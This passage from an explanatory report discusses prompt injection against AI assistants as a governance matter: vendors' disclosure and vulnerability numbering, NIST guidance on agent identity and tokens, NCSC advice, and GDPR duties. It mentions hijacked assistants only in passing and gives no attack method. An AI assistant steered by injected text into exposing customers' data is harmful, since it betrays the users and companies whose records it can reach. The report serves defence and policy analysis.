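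The lack of numbers also makes vendors hard to compare. To a buyer searching the catalogue, a company that publishes every serious flaw can look less safe than one that repairs them quietly. Numbering every small repair to a hosted service would overwhelm security teams with entries they can't act on, but this objection is weak for flaws that could have exposed customers' data. For those, even a dated notice without a number would help if the vendor stated which features were affected and for how long.

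Claude Desktop Extensions run on the customer's own computer, so the usual reason for not assigning a vulnerability number doesn't apply to them. The obstacle here is disagreement over whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, because a vendor that doesn't consider it one is unlikely to request a number.

### Guidance and legal duties

Most of what public bodies have published on this subject is advice. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of blog posts on identity and authorization for AI agents. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), argues for a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October and gives principles for the systems that manage agents' identities.

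Giving each agent its own identity would help an outside service distinguish the agent's requests from its user's, and would let an administrator cut off one agent without locking out the user, but it wouldn't reveal whose text caused a request.

NIST (2026) also completed guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers. The guidelines address token theft and offer less protection against a hijacked assistant.

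The NCSC's advice on prompt injection is also guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. But its choices may be harder to defend after a theft.

Binding duties come mostly from general law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations that handle personal data to protect them with measures appropriate to the risk, but it doesn't mention prompt injection or prescribe a confirmation step. It applies both to a company that connects an assistant to its customers' records and to the vendors that process those records for it, so a vendor's decision that some behaviour is "expected" doesn't release the company from its own duty. If the vendor won't change the behaviour, the company may have to restrict the connector or stop using it.
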